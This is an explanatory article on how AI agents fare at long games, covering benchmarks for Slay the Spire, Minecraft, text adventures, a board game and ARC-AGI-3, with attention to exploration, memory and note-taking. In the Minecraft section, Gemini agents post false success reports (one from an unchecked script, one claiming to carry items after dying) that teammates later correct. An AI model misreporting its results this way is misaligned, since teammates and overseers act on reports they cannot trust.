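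Other benchmarks besides BALROG pool many games. Hugging Face's *TextQuests*, for instance, presents one made from 25 old text adventures. Pooling can give a more reliable score than one playthrough of a single game, and so can having an agent play one long game many times.

### Playing Slay the Spire again and again

Slay the Spire is a card game in which the player climbs a tower, fighting monsters with a deck that grows along the way. A run involves hundreds of decisions about which card to play, which reward to take, what to buy and which path to follow. The map and cards change with each run, and the game has permadeath. It is much shorter than NetHack and has a series of increasingly hard difficulty levels.

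Epoch AI built its SpireClimb benchmark around Slay the Spire. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, whereas only months earlier they could barely win.

A single victory can't distinguish between those two situations. Take a model that wins 20% of its games at the hardest setting. The chance that it wins at least once in ten attempts is

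1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Anyone who keeps trying will very probably end up with a recording of a win, and the recording will look much like one from a model that wins nearly every time. The chance that the same model wins ten games in a row is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10,000,000.

Küttler and colleagues require ten ascensions in a row before they call NetHack solved. Even a model that wins 90% of its games would win ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

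The number of games matters just as much when the result is a win. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ascended in NetHack on its third attempt. At 95% confidence, one win in three games is consistent with a true win rate between about 1% and 90%. The win proves that the model can beat the game, which is an important result, but three games are too few to estimate how often it would.

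Repeated games also show where a player tends to fail. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, covers a study in which GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models played Slay the Spire at the top difficulty. They struggled badly in the second half of the game and died because they put safety first too often. Dangerous fights in this game tend to give the best rewards, so a player who avoids them stays healthy early on but presumably meets the later monsters with a weak deck. One loss would look like bad luck, so it takes many games to see that caution is the problem.

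### How much of a low win rate is luck

Slay the Spire involves a lot of chance, so a 20% win rate could mean that the models play poorly or that most games at the hardest setting can't be won. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine that isn't a language model and doesn't know in advance what the game will deal. It won 90 out of 100 games at that setting with one character, the Ironclad. A strong enough player can therefore win about nine games in ten with at least that character, so most of the gap between the language models and a perfect record is probably due to skill.

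Amber Eye started with almost no knowledge of the rules and reached its level of play through about 13.8 million games, played over a month on a desktop computer. It also examines some 262,000 positions before each move. The language models, by contrast, start with whatever their training data included about the game. The engine is therefore useful for measuring how winnable the game is, but much less useful for judging how well language models learn.

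The available human win rate is a poor baseline for judging whether 90% is superhuman. The developers of the sequel, Slay the Spire 2, say that human players win 16% of games at its lowest difficulty, according to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*. That figure presumably includes everyone who bought the game and lost their first few runs, and it applies only to the sequel.

### Getting better from one game to the next

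The runs in BALROG are independent, so a model starts its fifth game of NetHack with no memory of the first four. It may walk out of the dungeon by accident in several games, while a person who had done so once probably wouldn't do it again. Benchmarks that repeat a game can test whether agents learn from earlier attempts if they let them keep information between runs.

Epoch AI did so with Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game that models play repeatedly in the EBR-bench benchmark. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from experience. An average over all games doesn't measure such learning, because a model that plays well from the start and never improves might have the same average win rate as one that starts badly and improves steadily.

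Results from Slay the Spire 2 are a little more encouraging. The agent in AgenticSTS, a project at Alaya Lab and several universities, never sees a log of its past moves. Before each decision, the harness builds a fresh prompt from five stores: fixed instructions, a description of the current state with the available actions, the game's rules, summaries of earlier runs, and tactical advice for recurring situations. Anything the agent will need later has to be saved in one of these stores.

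In the main comparison at the lowest difficulty, The Decoder reports, the agent won 3 out of 10 games without the memory stores and 6 out of 10 with the tactical advice. These are small numbers. If the advice had made no difference and nine of the twenty games were going to be wins anyway, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 18% of the time. The benefit appeared with both human-written advice and advice generated from templates, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

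The difficulty level the agent reached is better evidence of learning. It reached levels 6 to 8 when it could keep learning between runs, but only levels 2 to 4 without that memory.

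## Tests of exploration and memory

Memory stores helped the Slay the Spire 2 agent, but we can't tell from its scores what it did wrong without them. Suppose a Minecraft agent never gets the iron it needs, although a chest in a nearby village is full of it. The agent may have failed to look, because it never went into the village. It may have failed to record the chest's location when it opened the chest before needing iron, and the next compaction erased that information. Or it may have the location in its notes but fail to use it, and dig for ore anyway. Better searching would help only in the first case.

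Researchers have built tests that focus on one or two of these failures, but none separates them perfectly. An apparent failure to explore sometimes has another cause.

### MineExplorer

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed *MineExplorer* to test exploration in Minecraft without also testing knowledge of the game. They started with 3,382 simple tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether a person who had never played could work out each one from common sense. Mining iron ore passed because people also dig ore out of rock in the real world, but building a Nether portal and brewing a healing potion did not. This filtering left 1,497 tasks.

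They then combined these into tasks with one to four subtasks, some of which have to come before others. The instruction is supposed to omit some of the earlier subtasks, so the agent has to notice, for example, that it needs a tool before it can mine a certain block.

Five language-model agents built each task. One chose the subtasks, and another built the scene and inspected it from inside the game. A third wrote rules for detecting completed subtasks, such as checking the inventory for coal. The last two checked for hidden reliance on Minecraft knowledge and for errors in the order of subtasks. People then reviewed the 1,039 tasks and kept 813, or 78%. When a single agent did all the work, 44% of its tasks passed review.

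Ju and colleagues tested 18 models that can interpret images. Each attempt lasted three minutes of game time, and the agent could see up to 20 earlier screenshots. The table gives the success rates of seven of the models.

| Model | 1 subtask | 2 subtasks | 3 subtasks | 4 subtasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 37.0% |
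| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 20.1% | 13.8% | 5.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 27.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking version | 22.3% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 8.1% |

The other eleven, including Llama, Kimi and smaller Claude and Gemini models, scored between 9% and 20% overall. All of these models are older than the ones that finished Minecraft and NetHack in the autumn.

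The average share of subtasks completed is more informative than the success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6 it hardly fell as subtasks were added, from 57% with two to 55% with three and 53% with four. With two subtasks, the model often completed only one. It completed 1.134 subtasks per task on average, and 0.654 of these came from the 32.7% of tasks in which it completed both. The remaining 0.48 must come from tasks in which it completed exactly one, so it completed one in 48% of tasks and neither in 19%. Completing a first subtask was no harder than in tasks with only one, since the model completed at least one 81% of the time, slightly more often than it completed single-subtask tasks.

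People watched Claude Opus 4.6's failures and sorted them by cause into six categories. The most common was navigation, in which the agent couldn't find its way to the target. Failure to gather a resource was another notable category. Clumsy actions and mistaking the goal were much less common than navigation failures, at about 10% each.

A navigation failure can come from not looking, but also from forgetting. In one run, the agent had to mine coal and trade with a villager for an iron helmet. It attacked the coal after about two seconds, failed to collect it, walked away and later lost its direction. The game advances a tenth of a second at a time, so if the harness stores every frame, 20 screenshots cover only two seconds. By then the agent would have had no picture of the coal it had left behind. (This instruction also names both subtasks, so failing to guess a hidden one can't explain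 the result.)

Claude Opus 4.6's task success rate rose from 23.0% when it kept one screenshot to 40.8% with ten, but barely changed with 20 (41.1%) and fell to 37.6% with 50. Ju and colleagues suggest that old images interfered with the current decision.

MineExplorer also concludes that models perceive the world better than they reason about it, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62% for perception and 55% for reasoning. But the benchmark doesn't test either ability separately. A completed subtask counts towards every ability it requires, so the scores show only that models fail subtasks involving reasoning more often than those involving perception, not that poor reasoning causes the failures.

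MineExplorer also tests short searches. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it took about seven seconds of game time on average, and attempts that started badly rarely recovered in the remaining minutes. The results are good evidence that these models struggled to connect a few nearby steps, but weaker evidence about how well they explore a world for hours.

### Counting wasted moves

Bad exploration is hard to identify because an agent that walks back through a room it knows may be wasting time or may be on its way somewhere. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, therefore count as errors only moves that no reasonable strategy would include. Their method needs the map and a record of the agent's moves, but no access to its reasoning.

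The agent moves one cell at a time through a grid. On each cell it learns its coordinates, which directions are open and whether the cell holds a task. Some tasks require others first, so the agent may find a task and have to come back after completing its prerequisites elsewhere. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX" so the model can't guess their order. The agent wins by completing the final task, the goal.

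At any moment there may be unexplored cells next to the ones the agent has visited, and *pending* tasks, which the agent has found and could now complete. These determine where it makes sense for the agent to go and what kind of error a wasted move is. "Exploitation" here means using knowledge the agent already has.

| Situation | Sensible targets | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| No pending tasks | Unexplored cells | Exploration |
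| The goal is pending | The goal | Exploitation |
| Other tasks pending, nothing left to explore | Pending tasks | Exploitation |
| Other tasks pending, unexplored cells remain | Both | Both |

If T is the set of targets and d is the shortest distance between two cells, a move from cell p to cell q has *gain* when

q is in T, or d(q, z) < d(p, z) for at least one target z in T

A move without gain is an error. This rule isn't enough when there are several targets, because an agent halfway between two of them could pace back and forth forever and always be getting closer to one. Park and colleagues therefore add a *stale score*, which measures repetition since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

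S = c + e + n

- c = (different connections used) − (different cells visited) + 1, which is the number of closed loops the agent has walked
- e = the number of times it crossed each connection beyond two, added up
- n = the number of times it visited each cell beyond two, added up

If there is more than one target, a move with gain still counts as an error when it raises S. Entering an unexplored cell or completing a pending task never counts as an error.

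In a small example, an agent is in a corridor of five cells, A to E. It started in C, looked into B, came back and has just entered D. A and E are unexplored, and no task is pending. The agent now makes six moves.

| Move | Cell | c | e | n | S | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
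| 4 | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 5 | C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 6 | B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |

Every move brings the agent closer to A or E, so the gain rule alone would not count any of them as an error. The first four moves are acceptable because even an efficient explorer may have to cross each connection twice. On move 5, the agent crosses between C and D for the third time and enters C for the third time. Both count as exploration errors because no task is pending. If B held the goal and the agent could complete it, B would be the only target, and any step towards D would immediately count as an exploitation error.

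Park and colleagues tested 13 models on nine kinds of map. Models that made few exploration errors nearly always had high success rates. On a logarithmic scale, exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. The test's design explains part of this, because the agent has three moves for each open cell on the map and will run out if it keeps revisiting cells. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of a run, Gemini kept entering new cells along its route, while Claude mostly headed straight for the goal.

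Park and colleagues had a simple program add a summary to every prompt, listing the cells the agent had visited, the ones it could still explore and the tasks it could now complete. The agent could have worked out all of this from its own history, yet with the summary GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. This suggests that many of the errors came from failing to use information the agents already had.

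So these agents had a full record but weren't using it well. This looked like a failure to explore, because an agent that doesn't realise it has already been down a corridor will go down it again. However, the summary also spared the model some reasoning, since the program worked out which cells were unexplored. Memory modules in Minecraft agents provide similar help. Telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploring also helped, raising its success rate from 63% to 80%, while telling it to prioritise known tasks lowered it to 50%.

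Lists of untried options also help outside games. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had five models choose experiments in a simulated laboratory with noisy measurements. Three of the models spent most of their budget re-testing candidates. When given a list of untried candidates, they re-tested less, and on real protein data two of them made much better final choices.

Training may be part of why agents explore too little. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how many important places and objects models found when exploring without a task. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple scripted strategies beat language models on every task. When the aim was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, another small Qwen model often settled on a minor peak and spent most of its remaining tries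 nearby. Both Qwen models are far from the frontier, so these habits may be weaker in larger models.

### TextQuests

Phan, Mazeika, Zou and Hendrycks, who describe TextQuests on Hugging Face, built the benchmark from 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The player reads descriptions and types commands, and a game can take a person over 30 hours. The harness keeps the full game history in the prompt, so an agent can't lose information by failing to record it.

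An agent plays each game twice, for up to 500 turns each time. In one run, the prompt includes Infocom's official hint booklet, which gives increasingly direct and often cryptic clues but no complete solution. The harness saves the game after every turn, so the agent can go back to any earlier point if it dies or gets stuck. Progress is the percentage of essential checkpoints the agent reaches, averaged over the games. Phan and colleagues chose this measure over the games' own scores because the games often award points for wandering off the main story.

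| Model | Progress without clues | Progress with clues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% |

These scores are from 2025 and the models are several generations old, but the pattern is still informative. Clues nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, so a large part of what it lacked was information that players normally get by exploring and experimenting. DeepSeek R1 gained only 8.6 points from the same booklets. Having the answer in the prompt doesn't help a model much if it can't work out which hint applies to the room it is in.

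Agents failed most clearly to use their history when finding their way. In *Wishbringer*, the player climbs a cliff and later has to come down by reversing the directions used on the way up. Most of the models struggled with this, even though the directions were all in the agent's history. In *Zork I*, models recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. Phan and colleagues also saw agents become more likely to repeat old actions as the history grew past 100,000 tokens. They don't count how often each problem occurred, so it isn't clear how much each one reduced progress.

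### Taking notes on a board game

Epoch AI's board game benchmark tests what an agent chooses to keep when a game is too long to fit in the prompt. It uses part of Earthborne Rangers, a game in which the player explores a wilderness with a deck of 24 cards. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through that part.

Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent plays the game ten times. It is told that the first eight playthroughs are for learning and that its score will be the better of the last two. The score is out of 21 objectives, which the agent has to discover for itself. For most models, the harness compacts the history when it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per playthrough. The agent can write notes to a folder, which is its only way to keep specific information across compactions.

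In July 2026, Epoch AI reported flat scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model played 30 times and stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player achieved. All three kinds of failure seem to have contributed.

The agents didn't explore enough different decks. Epoch AI divides the possible decks into 32 types and estimates that the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and at least one model never tried another.

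The agents also kept poor notes. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and wrote down irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

Good notes would not have been enough, however. When the researchers gave agents a guide with everything an experienced player could think of, the agents achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. They still made basic tactical mistakes, such as chasing objectives while enemies wore down their deck. They lost 2.1 cards per round to enemy damage, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that some of the original advice was too general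 for the agents to act on.

Since then, practice has begun to help. To measure its effect, Epoch AI compares two sets of runs:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs after eight for practice − best of two playthroughs with no practice

In July these scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. So the best agents now do better after practising, though the measure doesn't show whether they improve steadily from one playthrough to the next. Increasing the number of playthroughs from 10 to 18 made little difference.

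GPT-6 Astra scored higher on average than the median person in Epoch AI's human tests, partly because it discovered how to use one card to avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had found the same trick, but earlier models had played the card without discovering this use. The discovery was impressive exploration, but the trick made the game a worse test of other abilities, so Epoch AI banned the card in September.

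The amount of history the agent keeps also matters, and more isn't always better. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (nearly three objectives) when the harness compacted the history at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the context window was almost full, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction. GPT-5.5's result resembles MineExplorer's, where keeping 50 screenshots gave worse results than keeping 20.

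### One model, two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 provides the most direct comparison, because the same model played with two different kinds of memory. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one kind of memory and 99.9% with the other, but the two scores also used different amounts of reasoning, so memory alone may not explain the gap. ARC Prize reports results for every combination of memory and reasoning level.

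| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Preserved reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is large at every level, so the different settings don't explain it. The notes-only harness gives the model everything it needs to solve the game, but the model has to decide what to write down. The other harness gives the model back its earlier reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read.

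With notes alone, more reasoning per turn mostly helped a lot, but with preserved reasoning it made almost no difference. This is probably because a model with only its notes has to work out again whatever it didn't write down, and more thinking makes up for some of the loss. Consistent with this, GPT-6 Astra used 49% fewer tokens with preserved reasoning in the games it solved both ways. Oddly, low reasoning effort did worse than none. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that can't reason privately may put more of its thinking into text that it keeps.

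These results show that GPT-6 Astra can explore these games well enough to solve nearly all of them. At maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Most of its failures with notes alone must therefore have come from what information it carried forward or how it used that information. It may still have explored badly in those runs, but only because it had lost track of what it had already learned.

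The scores don't show whether a model failed to record information or failed to use what it had recorded. The published notes are precise and very compressed. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to coloured mechanisms in order. Such a plan leaves out why the model chose it and which ideas the model had already rejected, but the preserved reasoning may well contain both. Finding out whether the missing reasons caused the failures would require comparing the notes with the moves that followed.

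Isolating the effect of compaction would require one run with preserved reasoning and no compaction, and another with compaction and no preserved reasoning. The games are also short. People in ARC Prize's tests attempted about nine of them in 90 minutes. A harness that works for a ten-minute game with fixed rules may not preserve a plan through the many compactions of a NetHack game.

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what had happened. A model can record a rule in its notes and then fail to apply it on a later turn. This is less likely with code, because a route-finding program applies the rule whenever it runs.

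## Attempts to finish Minecraft in 2026

Short tests can show whether an agent remembers a chest or searches the same corridor twice, but it has to play a whole game to show whether it can combine such abilities. Four projects had agents try to finish Minecraft in September and October 2026, and in three of them the agents killed the Ender Dragon.

### Four runs under different rules

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had GPT-6 Astra play for 141 hours and streamed the attempt live. Astra used the computer's interface directly, much as a human player would, according to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra supera a otras IA en Minecraft* (2026). It collected some of the materials for Eyes of Ender and then lost them.

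AI Bengineering, a community project, gave Claude Opus 5 37 ready-made tools for high-level Minecraft tasks. The agent killed the dragon after 388 tool calls, with no human input after the prompt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*.

Ronak Malde, an engineer, paired Astra with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. According to ASCII.jp (2026), Astra set the next goal, Jev chose an action such as digging, crafting or attacking, and Mineflayer carried it out. Astra revised its plan in the background, so the character didn't have to stand still while the plan was updated.

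In the fourth run, which Faldor and colleagues describe, Google DeepMind put four Gemini 4 Argon agents into one world. The table compares all four runs. A dash marks details missing from a run's press coverage.

| | Vals AI | AI Bengineering | Malde | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Mostly Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra and Jev | Gemini 4 Argon (four players) |
| Interface | Screen and ordinary computer controls | High-level tools | Game data as text, with a choice of actions | JavaScript programs |
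| Difficulty | – | Normal | Peaceful | Easy |
| Seed | – | – | Chosen beforehand | Random |
| Human-made tools | – | 37 Minecraft tools | Mineflayer, a planned route and known coordinates | Mineflayer with its route-finding add-on |
| Time | 141 hours | 3 h 56 min | 8 min 43 s | 27 h 14 min |
| Deaths | – | 1 | – | 605 |
| Cost of the models | – | about $93 | about $1 | about $520 |
| Outcome | Lost its key items before reaching the dragon | Killed the dragon | Killed the dragon | Killed the dragon |

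The times can't be used to rank the agents. Malde chose the world and the route in advance, which left little to explore. Peaceful mode also removes the ordinary monsters, which caused 351 of the Gemini team's 605 deaths according to Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026). Those monsters include blazes, so the chosen world presumably offered some way around collecting blaze rods. The character killed the dragon with beds, which explode in the End when a player tries to sleep in them. The run needed only 35 calls to Astra and 131 to Jev, which is decent evidence that a slow planner and a fast chooser work well together, but it provides little evidence about finding one's way in an unfamiliar world.

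The Claude run is more impressive, because monsters do more damage on Normal difficulty than on Easy and the agent died only once. It made a tool call about every 36 seconds, so a typical call probably covered a fair amount of walking, digging or fighting. CodeHack's skills similarly spared the model many small decisions in NetHack. The two runs don't establish that one Claude agent plays better than four Gemini agents, because the Gemini agents had to write the equivalent of the Claude agent's tools themselves. The worlds may have differed too, and a fortress close to the starting point can save hours.

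Faldor and colleagues believe theirs is the first end-to-end completion of Minecraft by autonomous AI agents. They specify that nobody had scouted the seed and that the agents had no human-written, game-specific tools beyond the standard Mineflayer library. The claim depends on those conditions, because the Claude agent killed its dragon on September 15, about a month before their paper appeared.

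### How the Gemini team divided the work

The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game. They had to defeat the dragon, could use any means allowed by the rules of survival mode, and could decide how to share the work. General instructions, the same for every environment, also told them to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, write down lessons and report honestly. A fifth agent, the Observer, checked the players' claims against the game's records but never played.

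Ten minutes into the run, an agent called Janesick proposed a division of labour in the game's chat. Another, Auratian, replied with a different plan within a minute. The agents soon settled into roles. Bulicame mined for diamonds, Gyldenia collected food and other supplies, Auratian worked on the portal to the Nether, and Janesick turned iron ore into tools. They were lucky with the world, since Auratian found a village with 55 blocks of lava, which they needed to make obsidian.

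| Event | Time into the run |
|---|---|
| Portal to the Nether lit | 1 h 42 min |
| 15 ender pearls in a shared chest | about 5 h 30 min |
| Eyes of Ender made | 10 h 43 min |
| Portal to the End lit | 13 h 17 min |
| Arrival in the End | 13 h 33 min |
| Healing crystals identified as the problem | about 21 h |
| Last crystal destroyed | 26 h 34 min |
| Dragon killed | 27 h 14 min |

In the Nether, the team split up. Janesick found a fortress with blazes, while the other three hunted Endermen from shelters they built with ceilings two blocks high. The agents could look at Endermen from inside to make them teleport over, but Endermen are almost three blocks tall, so they couldn't get in.

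Getting the blaze powder home took much longer, more than six hours. Janesick burned to death carrying twelve portions of it, and a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, Auratian posted a rule for the whole team, and two minutes later Janesick added the cause and a fix.

The four agents took 27 hours, or 109 player-hours in total. Programs were running for only about 40% of that time, which leaves roughly 44 hours of actual play. That is close to the 45 hours that Faldor and colleagues give, from the website HowLongToBeat, as the median for people finishing the main story. The fastest human speedrunners need less than seven minutes on a random seed. These comparisons are loose, because the agents played on Easy and didn't have to aim or steer.

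The thinking between programs also accounted for the cost. The four players made about 24,000 model calls before the win and processed 1.35 billion tokens of input. Each call averaged about 56,000 tokens because it had to include much of what came before. A cache supplied 91% of the input at a lower price. The $520 in the table is based on Google's introductory price and would double at the standard price.

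### Notes that became code

The players ran 2,783 programs before the win, and about 600 of them (22%) ended in an error. These programs were attempts, so the rate is less worrying than it would be in finished software. A program that runs smoothly without doing its job is more dangerous than one that fails with an error, because the agent gets no error message to show that something is wrong.

The agents turned their fixes for recurring errors into helper functions, short pieces of code that later programs can call. Nineteen minutes into the run, Gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. A function with that fix appears in 655 programs, nearly a quarter of the total, and all four agents used it.

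The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs, including one that kept a character afloat in water and another that counted items. When a program exceeded its time limit, some of its code could keep running and give orders to a character that the next program was already trying to control. The agents added a counter that made the leftover code stop itself. It was the most widely used helper, and 1,519 programs refer to it.

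Voyager also saved working programs, but its researchers designed the library and the search that retrieved them. The Gemini agents were given only general instructions to build tools and record lessons, and they decided for themselves what to keep. As with the route-finding program in ARC-AGI-3's maze game, an agent could forget why crafting used to fail and still craft correctly by running a saved program.

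Other information, such as the positions of chests, portals and dangers, had to stay in written notes. The team kept these notes in a shared memory that persisted through each agent's compactions, so an agent could use a chest it had never seen.

### Finding the stronghold

A thrown Eye of Ender shows the direction of the nearest stronghold but not the distance. Janesick solved this by triangulation, throwing two eyes from different places and calculating where their paths would cross if extended.

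Each throw gives a straight line on the map. If P₁ and P₂ are the places where Janesick threw the eyes, and U₁ and U₂ are the directions in which they flew, the stronghold should be at the point where

P₁ + t₁U₁ = P₂ + t₂U₂

Here t₁ and t₂ are the unknown distances from the two places. The map has two coordinates, x and z, so the formula stands for two equations, which is enough to find two unknowns. Janesick's first line was

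x = 17.5 + 0.3237t₁  
z = −164.5 − 0.9461t₁

The second line crossed it at a distance of about 1,280 blocks, at the point (432, −1376). The room with the portal turned out to be at (463, −1406), which is

√(31² + 30²) ≈ 43

blocks away, or 43 metres, since a block is a metre wide.

At that distance, an error of one degree shifts a line sideways by about 22 blocks, so Janesick's program recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds during its short flight, to four decimal places. A person would have to judge the eye's direction by sight. Human speedrunners also triangulate strongholds, so the method was probably in the model's training data, but the model still had to write a program that worked in a running game. Janesick ran the calculation three minutes after the team had its eyes.

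### Lost eyes and false reports

The team then had to carry the eyes 1.3 kilometres to the stronghold. Auratian was carrying all twelve when it drowned, eight metres from Bulicame. The dropped eyes would vanish after five minutes, and collecting the materials for them had taken most of eleven hours.

Janesick and Auratian each told Bulicame in chat exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear. Bulicame, who was fortunately close by, picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes left. Agents receive chat messages only with the output of their next program, so a long program could have delayed the warning until it was too late.

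A lone player would have had to return to the spot from wherever it respawned. One advantage of a team is therefore that it can try again before the losses from the first attempt become permanent. Teams can also make a new kind of mistake, because agents act on what their teammates tell them.

In one case, one of Auratian's programs posted a false success message in the chat because it didn't check the result first. Auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later and explained that it came from "an unguarded script branch". In another, Janesick burned to death and one second later reported that it was coming back with twelve portions of blaze powder. Gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

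Either false report could have sent the team on to the next step without the materials for it. Voyager used a separate model call to check whether a task was complete, and made fewer than half as many discoveries without it. The Gemini agents checked themselves and each other, but their instructions asked them to verify results and report honestly, so these corrections were not unprompted. Two examples also don't show that the agents caught every false report.

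### Eight hours before the crystals

The team spent half of the run in the End, where the dragon killed the players 69 times. For a long time, what they learned from these deaths didn't bring them closer to winning.

The agents learned between attempts by reading the dragon's internal state from the game, including the number of its current phase of behaviour, and writing down rules. They wrote that a player should never wait on the platform where it arrives, and should approach the dragon only while it is perched. If the dragon got stuck, everyone had to leave the End so that the game would unload the area and reset it. The quickest way to leave is to jump into the void and reappear at a bed, as human players also do. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four agents did this within six minutes. Some of the 57 deaths in the void that Infobae lists were therefore deliberate, so the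 total of 605 slightly overstates how often things went wrong.

These rules could help a player survive and land more blows, but the dragon kept returning to full health. About 21 hours in, Auratian pointed out that the ten crystals on the obsidian pillars were healing the dragon, then worked out that players could reach them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beside a pillar, climbing up, punching the crystal and digging back down. The team took another four hours and 40 minutes to destroy all ten. Bulicame struck the final blow against the dragon 39 minutes later, with 2.5 of its own 20 health points left.

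The team took roughly eight hours after arriving in the End to make its most important discovery, which was what the crystals do. This is striking because the crystals' effect is basic knowledge about the fight, and Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft. The model could very probably have explained the crystals if asked. GPT-4o showed the same gap between knowledge and action in BALROG, where it could state that the stairs led out of the dungeon but took them anyway.

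Lack of information is a less convincing explanation, because the agents' programs could read the dragon's health and so could have shown that something was restoring it. A program could presumably have listed the crystals too, though an agent sees only what its program prints, and nobody may have thought to print them. The agents misunderstood the problem and kept improving their answer to the wrong one, and extra tries don't help much with that kind of mistake.

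The team still deserves some credit for recovering. It kept pursuing the goal through more than seven hours of failure, and once it had the right explanation, it carried out a tedious and dangerous plan ten times. Gyldenia, which had spent the early game gathering food, destroyed six of the crystals.

### Potatoes after the explosion

GPT-6 Astra's run for Vals AI also included one major loss. The agent had built a semi-automatic blaze farm in the Nether and collected six blaze rods. It then found a warped forest and killed Endermen for three ender pearls, according to Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* (2026). Each rod makes two portions of blaze powder, so Astra had enough powder for all twelve eyes of ender, but it had only a quarter of the pearls.

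Astra stored its most valuable items in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes near players, destroyed the chest, its contents and the bed where Astra would reappear after dying. Astra discovered the loss only later and then farmed potatoes for several hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

Viewers and reporters described the agent as sad or defeated, but Infobae points out that the behaviour doesn't show that Astra feels anything like frustration or sadness. Growing food is a reasonable first step for a player with no items, and half an hour of it would have been unremarkable. But the explosion can't have reached the blaze farm, which was in the Nether, and the agent had already found a place with Endermen. It could have made new tools and gone back to both, but it spent hours on food without returning to the steps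 that led to the dragon.

After the loss, Astra wrote in notes quoted by Beebom that it should always carry critical items and never again leave them in an unguarded chest. The note mentions keepInventory, a setting that lets players keep their belongings when they die. If that setting was on, carrying everything was the safe choice. The same advice would have been doubtful under the Gemini team's rules, since that team lost powder and nearly lost its eyes because players died while carrying them, and its pearls had been in a shared chest.

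Other notes reminded Astra that the tall green thing it had taken for a creeper was sugar cane, and that it shouldn't waste another night chasing pigs. These could help it avoid repeating its mistakes, but none was a plan for replacing what it had lost. The Gemini agents, by contrast, usually combined a new rule with another attempt at the same job.

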